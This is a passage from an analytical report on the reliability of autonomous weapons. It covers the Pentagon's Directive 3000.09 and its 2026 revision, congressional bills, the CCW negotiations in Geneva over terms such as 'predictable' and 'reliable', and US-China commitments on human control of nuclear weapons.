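| Army command network, 2025 | Open access, no logs, unchecked software | Repair | About a month, according to Anduril |
| Minab school, 2026 | Missed note in an old database | Repair proposed: automated cross-checks | Not yet known |
| Lavender in Gaza | Wrong about 10% of the time, according to anonymous officers | Wider use, according to the same officers | Not known |

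## How military doctrine treats unreliable autonomy

Outsiders stopped the Sergeant York and limited the Patriot only after the Army had them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 brings in outside judgement earlier. Senior officials who do not run the programme must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service.

### From doubt to procedure

The Department of Defense wrote the original 2012 directive to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and it kept that aim in 2023. The current version defines "failure" broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, decoys, operators' mistakes and situations nobody anticipated. An unintended engagement is any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, such as friendly troops or a bus.

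Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds. The drone is autonomous, because no operator picks out the tanks. If an operator chose one particular column of tanks before launch, the drone would be semi-autonomous even if it flew and aimed itself, and it would not need the senior officials' approval. A drone that can work either way counts as autonomous. The Army then has to go through four stages:

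1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design. It must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keep attacks within the intended time and area, and account for risks to bystanders. The Army also needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
2. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
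3. Before the drone enters service, senior officials check the test results, the training and the operators' controls. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research.
4. Afterwards the Army monitors the drone and tests any changes. It needs a new senior review if new software, missions, surroundings, targets or enemy countermeasures take the drone substantially outside the original approval.

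These stages address several of the problems that make test results misleading, including clever enemies and frequent updates. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. Instead, it requires stronger evidence when an unintended engagement could do more harm. That is sensible, since a drone with one warhead can do less damage than a swarm, but two honest reviewers could still disagree about whether 30 clean trials are enough or 3,000 are needed. The directive makes the research chief responsible for work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not set any.

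Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Pentagon therefore expects some faults to appear in use, and approves a weapon partly because engineers can fix them.

### Exemptions and waivers

Several kinds of autonomous weapon need the tests but not the senior review. The main group is weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects while an operator supervises. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980. Its operator can switch it to automatic when missiles arrive faster than a person can track them. The Patriot seems to be exempt from the senior review too, despite its record. Decades of use are a reason to trust such weapons, but the Patriot's decades of use also showed why someone outside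 the programme should re-examine them.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that is not itself a weapon, so it excludes programs that only suggest targets, such as Project Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised a related worry, that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

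The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the testing, in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) treats this as a loophole. Congress has since narrowed it slightly with *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to notify legislators of such waivers.

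### What the directive permits

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it, stresses that the phrase appears nowhere in the text. He imagines a pilot launching a missile into an area where communications have failed. The missile uses image-recognition software to find an enemy aircraft, and nobody can call it back. In his view, this still meets the requirement for human judgement, because a commander authorised the attack and the pilot chose to fire.

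Even people inside the Pentagon have misread the directive. In June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited it as saying that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz writes that many people in the department once believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons altogether, and that such myths have created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to building them.

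If Horowitz is right, some American officials held back because a misreading led them to expect trouble from the bureaucracy, regardless of how good the weapon was. A clearer memo could end that kind of restraint without any improvement in the technology. But Horowitz wants the military to adopt more autonomy, and he does not name a weapon that the myths stopped.

### From 2012 to Memorandum 11

By 2022 the original directive was ten years old, and Pentagon rules required officials to cancel, extend or revise it. Horowitz lists other reasons for the revision, including advances in AI and the war in Ukraine, where jamming had shown the value of weapons that can work without a radio link. Jamming makes remote control unreliable, and evidence of that unreliability was an argument for more autonomy.

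The 2023 version of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added a flow chart, a list of ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits, and that Horowitz told reporters it was "not a major policy change". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quotes an official who expected AI to play a growing role in weapons. Critics agreed that little had changed and objected for that reason. The International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warns that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them.

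Three years later, the Trump administration began to revise the rules around the directive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says Hegseth's January strategy apparently dropped the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement. The directive still contained it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year.

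The memorandum does not specify which safeguards to remove. The update must follow a general four-part policy, two parts of which are in tension. The part on speeding up adoption requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while the part on assurance requires them to test AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Whoever redrafts the directive has to decide whether a second senior review is an unnecessary barrier or part of rigorous testing.

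The passage on assurance also shows that reliability can mean different things. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Under this policy, a model that works can count as defective because its supplier could switch it off, even if the supplier would do so out of restraint.

Experts disagreed about how much the order changed. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the former National Security Agency official Vinh Nguyen describes speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off", but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz finds more continuity than change. He mainly questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use.

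The yearly review may matter as much as the first update. CSIS notes that it puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Officials could use the reviews to add tests as new faults emerge, but they will also have a regular occasion to remove limits as the technology improves. Rosert and Sauer expect objections based on mistakes to lose force in this way.

### A deadline that passed quietly

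The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by 5 December, so the public does not know what it will change or has already changed in private. The 2023 text seems to remain in force. Legislators may know more, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

Hegseth has been reorganising the people who would have to follow it. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations" and to have powers like those of an armed service. A memo of 30 November gives it the mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary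 legislation, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

Putting buyers and users together could expose faults sooner, because the people who fly a drone would deal directly with those who order it. It could also weaken the outside control that mattered in the Sergeant York and Patriot cases. The directive applies to the whole department, so the command's autonomous weapons would still need outside approval unless the revision removes it.

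### Friendly fire and foreign bases

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, made the most direct appeal to unreliability. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to the civilians of countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict the use of their bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident.

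His reasoning increases both the loss from a failure and the likelihood of one in the threshold model. In the original example, a success gained 10 points and a failure lost 30, so the threshold was 25 per cent. If a failure could also lose the army the use of a base, and the total loss rises to 190 points, the threshold falls to 10/200, or 5 per cent. Deaths of foreign civilians then become a loss to the army itself. A failure rate measured in peacetime will also be too low if an enemy later tries to provoke failures.

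Gallego asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for limiting harm to civilians. He did not ask for any weapon to be kept out of service. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wanted answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after he wrote, and no reply seems to have become public since.

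In that interview he gave a different reason for concern, which was that taking people out of the decision to kill makes killing easier, "which means it's easier for you to go to war." Better engineering would make that problem worse. His letter to the Pentagon relied on harm to American forces and interests, perhaps because he expected a defence secretary to find that argument harder to dismiss.

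### A bill to maximise autonomy and check it

Two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, wanted to put much of the directive into law, where a defence secretary could not change it alone. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) begins with a policy few campaigners for restraint would choose, which is to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight.

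Their bill is stricter than the directive in some ways and looser in others. Reviews would begin before prototyping, a stage the directive doesn't cover. Approval would last three years, after which officials would have to check the weapon again. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to ensure that each covered system works against an enemy who adapts, however the armed services bought it. But a single under secretary would conduct the reviews, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon entered service, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree.

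One exemption comes close to writing Ronald Arkin's argument into law. It would let the defence secretary use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if he found it "safer and more reliable" than approved alternatives that people supervise. He would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

This comparison is easier to make than Arkin's between machines and soldiers, because both weapons would have been tested. But if the supervised weapon wrongly fires in 8 of every 1,000 encounters and the unsupervised one in 3, testers would still need about 3,400 trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

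Read literally, the exemption in the bill Coons and Reed introduced would also mean that a weapon shown to be reliable once is no longer covered by the bill's requirement to show this again after an update. An exempt weapon is not subject to the bill's general policy or reviews, and the test office's duties cover only systems subject to that policy. The directive's own testing rules would still apply, as long as the Pentagon kept them.

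### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted most of the Coons-Reed text on 10 June, as part of the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Republican majority accepted it. The committee's version would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to keep records of how they select targets. The text would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, however good the AI is.

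The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could help the armed forces learn from minor mistakes, as Waymo does, though the public might never see it.

The test office would have to enforce much of this. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, on top of recent staff cuts. A testing rule works only if someone has the time and money to run the tests. With a smaller office, weapons would either wait a long time for testing or pass with only token checks.

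The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would direct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but would leave the details to the Pentagon. The two chambers have to agree on one text. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress that autumn to include strong rules, and the bill does not appear to have become law by 5 December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to start again.

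### Whether this is a restraint coalition

| Proposal | Main reason | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego's letter | Friendly fire, harm to allies, loss of bases | Answers about safeguards | No public reply |
| Coons-Reed bill | Oversight of systems that could fail | Tests, reviews every three years | Mostly absorbed into the Senate committee's text |
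| Kelly's provision | Human authority over lethal force | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Partly absorbed into the same text |
| Senate committee's text | Human control, reliability | Tests, manual control, incident records, a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions | Approved in committee, apparently not law |
| House committee's text | Keeping policy up to date | A revised directive | Approved in committee, apparently not law |

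These legislators want rules that keep human control, so they meet the minimum definition of a restraint coalition, but most of them do not want to reduce the number of autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, much as Hegseth intends to, and it supports wider use of generative AI. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds that the senators' proposals still leave important gaps in protection for civilians.

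Almost everyone can agree on reliability, because supporters of autonomy want weapons that work and critics want something to slow deployment. But several members of the group have other reasons for belonging. Senator Mark Kelly argues that humans should keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Neither objection depends on how often the weapons fail. Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants the rules to account for what adversaries are building, which could become a reason to relax the rules.

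Liang attributes the recent interest to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy, including its fight with Anthropic over limits on the company's models. The strike on the school at Minab had already drawn scrutiny to AI targeting. This timing suggests that the group did not come together because of a failed test. Distrust of the people in charge seems to have mattered at least as much as distrust of the machines, and Republicans could vote for both when they were presented as concerns about reliability. If so, the group might survive if the weapons improved but dissolve under a president its members trusted.

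### British, NATO and Chinese approaches

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its policy in 2022 and followed it with a directive on "dependable" AI in 2024. The ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand, so the phrase leaves about as much room for judgement as the American wording.

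NATO made reliability one of six principles for military AI in 2021. Its members agreed to give each system well-defined uses and to test it for those uses throughout its life. The wording closely follows the American principle in Directive 3000.09. Shared language may help allies accept one another's test results, but the principle does not oblige any of them to give up a weapon.

Chinese officers and defence researchers express many of the same doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of the Washington research centre CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The concerns in them include poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders could not understand well enough to trust. A coalition between rivals would need both to have such doubts. But journal articles do not bind commanders, and the military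 could also use a list of obstacles to decide what to fix. The articles show that Chinese experts recognise the problem, but not whether their commanders would delay a weapon because of it.

### A brake or a licence

Testing rules restrain an army while a weapon is failing its tests, but help put the weapon into service once it passes. Under the directive's flow chart, the programme proceeds if the senior officials agree, and the system is not to be developed or fielded if they refuse.

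Horowitz argues for seeing the rules mainly as a licence. He describes the reviews as a simple checklist of what any weapon should be able to do, and thinks passing them can make soldiers more willing to use an unfamiliar weapon. The officers in Lushenko's experiment also trusted internationally regulated systems more. If so, evidence of unreliability has the perverse effect of creating a review that a weapon's supporters can later cite to answer the critics who asked for it.

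There are also good reasons to think the rules slow and limit the use of autonomous weapons. Reviews take time, and even an approved weapon must keep its attacks within a set time and area. A service that wants to use its tank-hunting drone against people or in a city needs another review. Ruling out rare failures takes so many trials that an honest reviewer could withhold approval for years.

The best test would be a count of the weapons that reviewers had refused, sent back or limited, but no such count is public. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The most informative figure is from 2019, seven years after the first directive, when the Pentagon reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch.

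That zero has at least three possible explanations. The armed services may have avoided autonomous weapons because they feared the review or thought the weapons were banned, which would count as restraint. They may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, for instance by having an operator choose each target. That would also keep a person in control, at least until someone changed the software. Or the technology may not have been good enough to propose, in which case the directive did not prevent any weapons.

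Rivalry could now push reviewers towards approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some American defence leaders think the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A reviewer who shares that view will accept a higher chance of failure, just as the army in the threshold model does once its rival has deployed. The directive requires only "sufficient confidence", so accepting that risk would not break a rule.

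Horowitz told NOTUS he was not especially worried about the coming revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable for failures that endanger American troops. But the military's interest in reliability offers less protection against failures that mostly harm other people, or against a secretary who has said that delay is the greater risk. In those cases, it will matter whether officials outside the programme can still refuse a weapon, whether an update still triggers new tests, and whether anyone has to report a waiver before the weapon is used.

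## Whether rival states can agree on reliability

A Pentagon official can refuse to approve an American weapon, but not a Russian or Chinese one. For rival states to hold back together because a weapon is unreliable, they need to agree on how reliable it has to be. A draft text in Geneva contained the beginnings of such an agreement in the summer of 2026, but the governments discussing the draft removed that part in September.

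Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a set of "elements" for an agreement on autonomous weapons. Later talks could turn these into a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group worked by consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block the text.

### Four words in a draft

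The dispute was over the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". The last two concern whether people can understand what a weapon did. A drone that destroys a bus is traceable if investigators can reconstruct from its records what it detected and did, and explainable if somebody can say why it classified the bus as a tank.

| Version of the text | Which of the four words it used |
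|---|---|
| December 2025 | None |
| July 2026 | All four |
| 3 September 2026 | Predictable, reliable and traceable |
| Adopted text, September 2026 | None |

The words had also appeared before December. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that people at an online meeting in January noticed that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that in March Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore all four terms, and Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs just to reach consensus. The terms were back in the draft final report, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) dates to 7 July.

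Even without the four words, the December draft contained a ban that depended on predictability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also said states should test their weapons in realistic simulations, limit where they operate and be able to switch them off in time.

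The ICRC wanted to keep both the ban and the four words. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that together they put into practice an existing rule, the prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A commander must aim at a military target and limit the harm to everyone else, which he can't do if he doesn't know where the drone will strike or how often it makes mistakes. The ICRC also thinks human control means little unless the functions that identify and attack targets are adequately predictable and reliable.

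The ban would have stopped an army from using a faulty drone in any situation where nobody could foresee and limit what it would do. The four words were weaker because they came in a paragraph about what states "should" do, and the army could have complied with them by repairing the drone and then deploying it.

The ICRC also proposed two limits that would apply however good the software became. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A drone could recognise that bus perfectly and still kill civilians, because the bus would look the same after it stopped being a lawful target.

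### How reliable is reliable enough

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. On the second day, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep all four terms. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, records the next day's debate.

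Ukraine's delegate defended the paragraph's wording as common sense, arguing that any responsible user or commander must want a weapon to be reliable and predictable. This appeal to self-interest carries some weight coming from a country that depends on drones to survive. But if every responsible army already wants reliable weapons, an international rule matters mainly for armies that are irresponsible, in a hurry or indifferent to the people their mistakes kill, and those armies have the least reason to accept one.

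Other governments asked how much reliability the text required. Singapore's delegate said the United Arab Emirates and others were still raising this question. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to insert "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain preferred "sufficiently". Australia explained that a weapon has to be predictable and explainable enough for people to make sound judgements about it and keep its effects lawful.

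The following day, Türkiye made the strongest case for a qualifier. Its delegate said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a system that learns, or for any other complex system, including a human operator. That is correct, and Pakistan, which wanted to keep the words, agreed that it wasn't asking for perfection.

The qualifier makes the promise easier to accept because it lets each government decide what is adequate. If a drone wrongly fires in 3 of every 1,000 encounters, one government could call it adequately reliable and another could refuse to use it, and both could claim to follow the text. Nobody proposed a number in either afternoon's debate. Vague terms make it hard for one rival to show that another has broken a promise, though they don't always ruin an agreement. The 1995 laser treaty, for example, requires armies to take "feasible" precautions.

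"Traceable" caused a different problem. Britain's delegate pointed out that engineers usually use the word for the ability to reconstruct a system's data, history and reasoning, not for tracing a strike back to the person responsible. Britain thought "explainable" would express the engineering meaning more clearly. Pakistan replied the next day that it could not see how to hold anyone accountable without traceability.

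The University of Nottingham offered definitions of all four terms. It defined reliability as the probability that a weapon and its expected effects work correctly, which testers could at least try to measure. These definitions would have addressed the complaint that nobody knew what the words meant, but the United Arab Emirates still would not have known how high the probability had to be.

### Whether the words were needed

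The delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested that writing the substance of the four ideas into the rest of the text would work better than listing them as labels in one paragraph. The delegate argued that the text already contained most of that substance.

| Word | Where Utrecht University found the same idea |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate |
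| Reliable | Provisions on testing, biased data and stable performance |
| Explainable | Provisions that people should understand a weapon's abilities and limits |
| Traceable | Hardly anywhere, though it would help investigations |

To fill the last gap, Utrecht proposed a one-sentence request that states keep records, such as operating logs, so they could review what a weapon had done.

The argument is convincing for predictability, because a ban on unforeseeable effects is stronger than a request for predictable weapons. It is less convincing for reliability, because a government can test a drone, find that it fails in one of every five attempts, and deploy it anyway without breaking a rule that only requires tests. The testing provision was also getting weaker. Utrecht's delegate objected that the latest draft no longer called for tests in "variable" environments, so an army could test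 its weapon in a few conditions unlike those it would face in war.

### Who asked for the deletion

On the morning of 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft that dropped "explainable" and kept the other three words. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that some governments did not regard the terms as part of the laws of war, or did not agree on their meaning, while many others considered the paragraph very important. He tried to satisfy both sides by clarifying it.

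In the afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, the United States delegate went further and said he would prefer to delete the whole provision. He was willing to work on the ideas but expected them to need much more time, and the session was due to end the next day. Israel supported deletion. Its delegate objected especially to "traceable" and said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the laws of war.

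Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru all defended the paragraph, though several offered to adjust the wording. Switzerland asked how an army could obey the law, for example when estimating harm to civilians, if it could not predict what its weapon would do. Peru said that if others wanted to delete more words, it would ask to restore "explainable".

In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for further work, and the governments settled the remaining disputes in closed meetings. They finished early on 5 September, but the official date is the 4th because the chair had formally stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains none of the four terms.

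Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the countries that weakened the text as a whole, but the public debate on this provision points to the United States and Israel. Russia's delegate spoke that afternoon only about the neighbouring provision on testing, and proposed simpler wording that kept realistic simulations. Russia may still have opposed the four words in private, and delegations may have made trades in the closed meetings that no transcript records.

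The United States does care about reliability. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI include "traceable" and "reliable." The American delegate also rejected a provision that states should review weapons again after major modifications, although Directive 3000.09 already requires this of American forces. The United States was refusing to let other governments hold it to standards it had set for itself.

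An innocent explanation is that the American delegation was checking the whole text for wording that might misstate countries' legal duties. For example, it asked to delete "must" from the opening of the paragraph on legal reviews because governments have different obligations. "Predictable" has no settled legal meaning, so a careful lawyer would hesitate to accept it. A less innocent explanation is that the administration was rewriting its own rules on autonomous weapons at the time and wanted to be free to loosen them. The American delegate's public remarks are consistent with both explanations.

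Israel may also have opposed "traceable" out of concern for secrecy, though it did not give this reason. Records that make a weapon traceable could also show outsiders how it works. Israel and Türkiye both export military drones. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the group adopted its report that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

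### What remained in the text

The loss of the four words matters less if the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects survived, but the evidence on whether it did is incomplete. On 3 September the United States delegate said his country still had technical concerns about the ban and suggested that it overlapped with other paragraphs. Russia wanted softer wording, "must not be used" instead of "it is prohibited to use".

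Four days after the session, in den Bosch described the result to a committee preparing the November conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records him as saying that the text included prohibitions based on the laws of war and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Human Rights Watch says that the text restricts weapons that cannot comply with those laws. Neither account mentions the ban. Türkiye's statement on the last day of the session lists paragraph 32 among the paragraphs that set out what states "must" do. The ban had been paragraph 32, but the group had renumbered some paragraphs by then, so the statement may refer to a different one.

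The final report, listed as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, may therefore no longer contain the ban as a separate rule. The laws of war would forbid indiscriminate attacks either way, but an explicit ban would make it harder for a government to argue that it had complied because it aimed an unpredictable weapon at a lawful target.

Arguments that did not depend on reliability did no better. The adopted text also dropped its reference to ethical considerations and did not include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The same governments would have been hard to persuade with appeals to human dignity, which some campaigners rely on because better engineering cannot remove a moral objection.

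### The November compromise

The CCW's parties met again in November to decide what to do with the elements. Supporters of a treaty wanted permission to start negotiating one, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they got less than that on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an international instrument, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

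The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Israel also opposed binding rules and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that most governments wanted a binding agreement, but countries with the technology were reluctant.

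Russia had explained its position more fully in September. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons had big advantages that could significantly reduce the harm they cause. This resembles Ronald Arkin's hope that machines will behave better than soldiers. But Arkin wanted a moratorium until somebody showed that they did, while Russia treated the expected improvement as a reason not to adopt new rules now.

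The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Both reactions are fair. For the first time in more than ten years of talks, the group must write an instrument rather than discuss what might go into one. But the decision is not yet restraint, because it does not require any army to delay, limit or give up a weapon.

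The supporters do form a restraint coalition, because they are pressing others to accept a rule. Losing the four words does not seem to have divided them. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. After the September session the count was 76 states, including 70 parties, which is a majority of the parties. In November the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. This test is looser, so the figure doesn't prove that the coalition grew. Human Rights Watch had wanted the four words kept, but it still considered the text good enough to start negotiations.

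### How much the consensus rule explains

One explanation for these results is that the CCW's procedure failed, in which case they show little about what most governments think of reliability. Consensus lets a few countries delete words that dozens want. In September more delegations spoke for the disputed provision than asked to remove it, and it might well have survived a majority vote. In November objections from a few powerful parties kept a majority from starting treaty negotiations.

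However, consensus gives every party the same veto, and only some of them benefited from it. Austria, Germany, Ireland and others regretted that the September draft no longer discouraged states from making or stockpiling unlawful autonomous weapons. Any of them could have blocked the report until the others restored the paragraph that did so. They accepted the loss because they needed a text to take to the November conference. A government that is content with existing law loses little when talks collapse, so its threat to block them is more believable. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, when refusing them would have put three years of work at risk.

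The rule also does not explain why the United States and Israel objected to the words. Under a different procedure they would still have objected, by staying out of the agreement. Governments that gave up on the CCW made separate treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are stronger than anything the CCW's members could agree on, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

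Supporters of a treaty therefore have to choose between a weak text that includes the major military powers and a strong one that leaves them out. A strong treaty could still create stigma and limit what its members build. But in the threshold model, a coalition helps only if each army expects its rivals to hold back, and Austria's promise not to use an unreliable drone does little to reassure Ukraine about Russia.

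### Fear of error and fear of power in Geneva

In the debate over the four words, governments almost always gave reasons to do with error. They spoke of foreseeing effects, protecting civilians, training operators and working out afterwards what had gone wrong. Nobody defended the words by arguing that autonomous weapons would be too effective.

Elsewhere, some countries did raise fears about weapons that work reliably. India wanted a provision against theft and illicit acquisition, and Armenia was worried about transfers to others. Russia proposed restoring a passage from 2019 that listed proliferation and terrorists among the risks, alongside unintended attacks and loss of control. A terrorist with a stolen drone is more dangerous if the drone is reliable. These proposals attracted some support, but the countries making them did not use them to argue for giving up the weapons.

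Delegates also said little about evidence. In the debates on the afternoons of 2 and 3 September, they argued about whether words had a legal meaning, and no one backed a position with a test result, an accident or a failure rate. The talks are therefore a poor test of whether proof that a particular weapon fails would change a government's position. They do show that delegates could agree in principle that weapons should be reliable without agreeing on a common rule, even with wording as mild as "adequately".

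### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China found it easier to agree on a simpler rule for nuclear weapons, which are much more dangerous. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The Lima statement avoids the questions that troubled the experts in Geneva. It doesn't require anyone to define reliability, choose an acceptable error rate or retest a system after an update. A government keeps its promise as long as a person, not a machine, makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can easily check this from outside, but both sides at least know what they promised.

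The promise was also easy to make, since neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision. A small advantage in speed would hardly justify the risk. Suppose letting AI decide gains a country 10 points when it works and loses it 1 million when it starts a nuclear war by mistake. The country would then do better to hold back if the AI fails more than about once in 100,000 decisions. Showing that the AI fails less often than that would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run even one realistic trial of a nuclear crisis.

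In its account of the meeting, the White House mentioned only the "potential risks" of military AI and the need to develop it prudently, not whether the two leaders feared that AI would make mistakes or that it would be too powerful. Fear of mistakes is the more natural reading, because keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons guards against a machine's mistakes but does not make the weapons less destructive. Such a mistake would be intolerable, though, only because the weapons are so destructive. The same combined fear of mistakes and nuclear destruction led to the hotline of 1963, and in neither case did the governments have to fear what a rival's new technology could achieve.

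A wider proposal met more resistance in late 2025, when the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The Assembly decides such questions by majority, so the consensus rule cannot explain their opposition. The two countries may have objected to letting states without nuclear weapons discuss how the two run their arsenals.

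They may also have wanted to remain free to use AI in parts of nuclear command other than the final decision. Armed forces can use AI to watch for missiles, sort intelligence and suggest responses, and the promise made in Lima covers none of this. If a president ordered a strike because an AI system falsely detected incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision.

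## What firms did when they judged AI too unreliable

A government that has made no commitments to its rivals may still face limits set by its own AI supplier. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It gave a different main reason for each refusal, so the dispute allows a nearly direct comparison of the two kinds of argument. Insurers and robotaxi companies have also had to decide how far to trust AI, with their own money at stake.

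### Two refusals, two reasons

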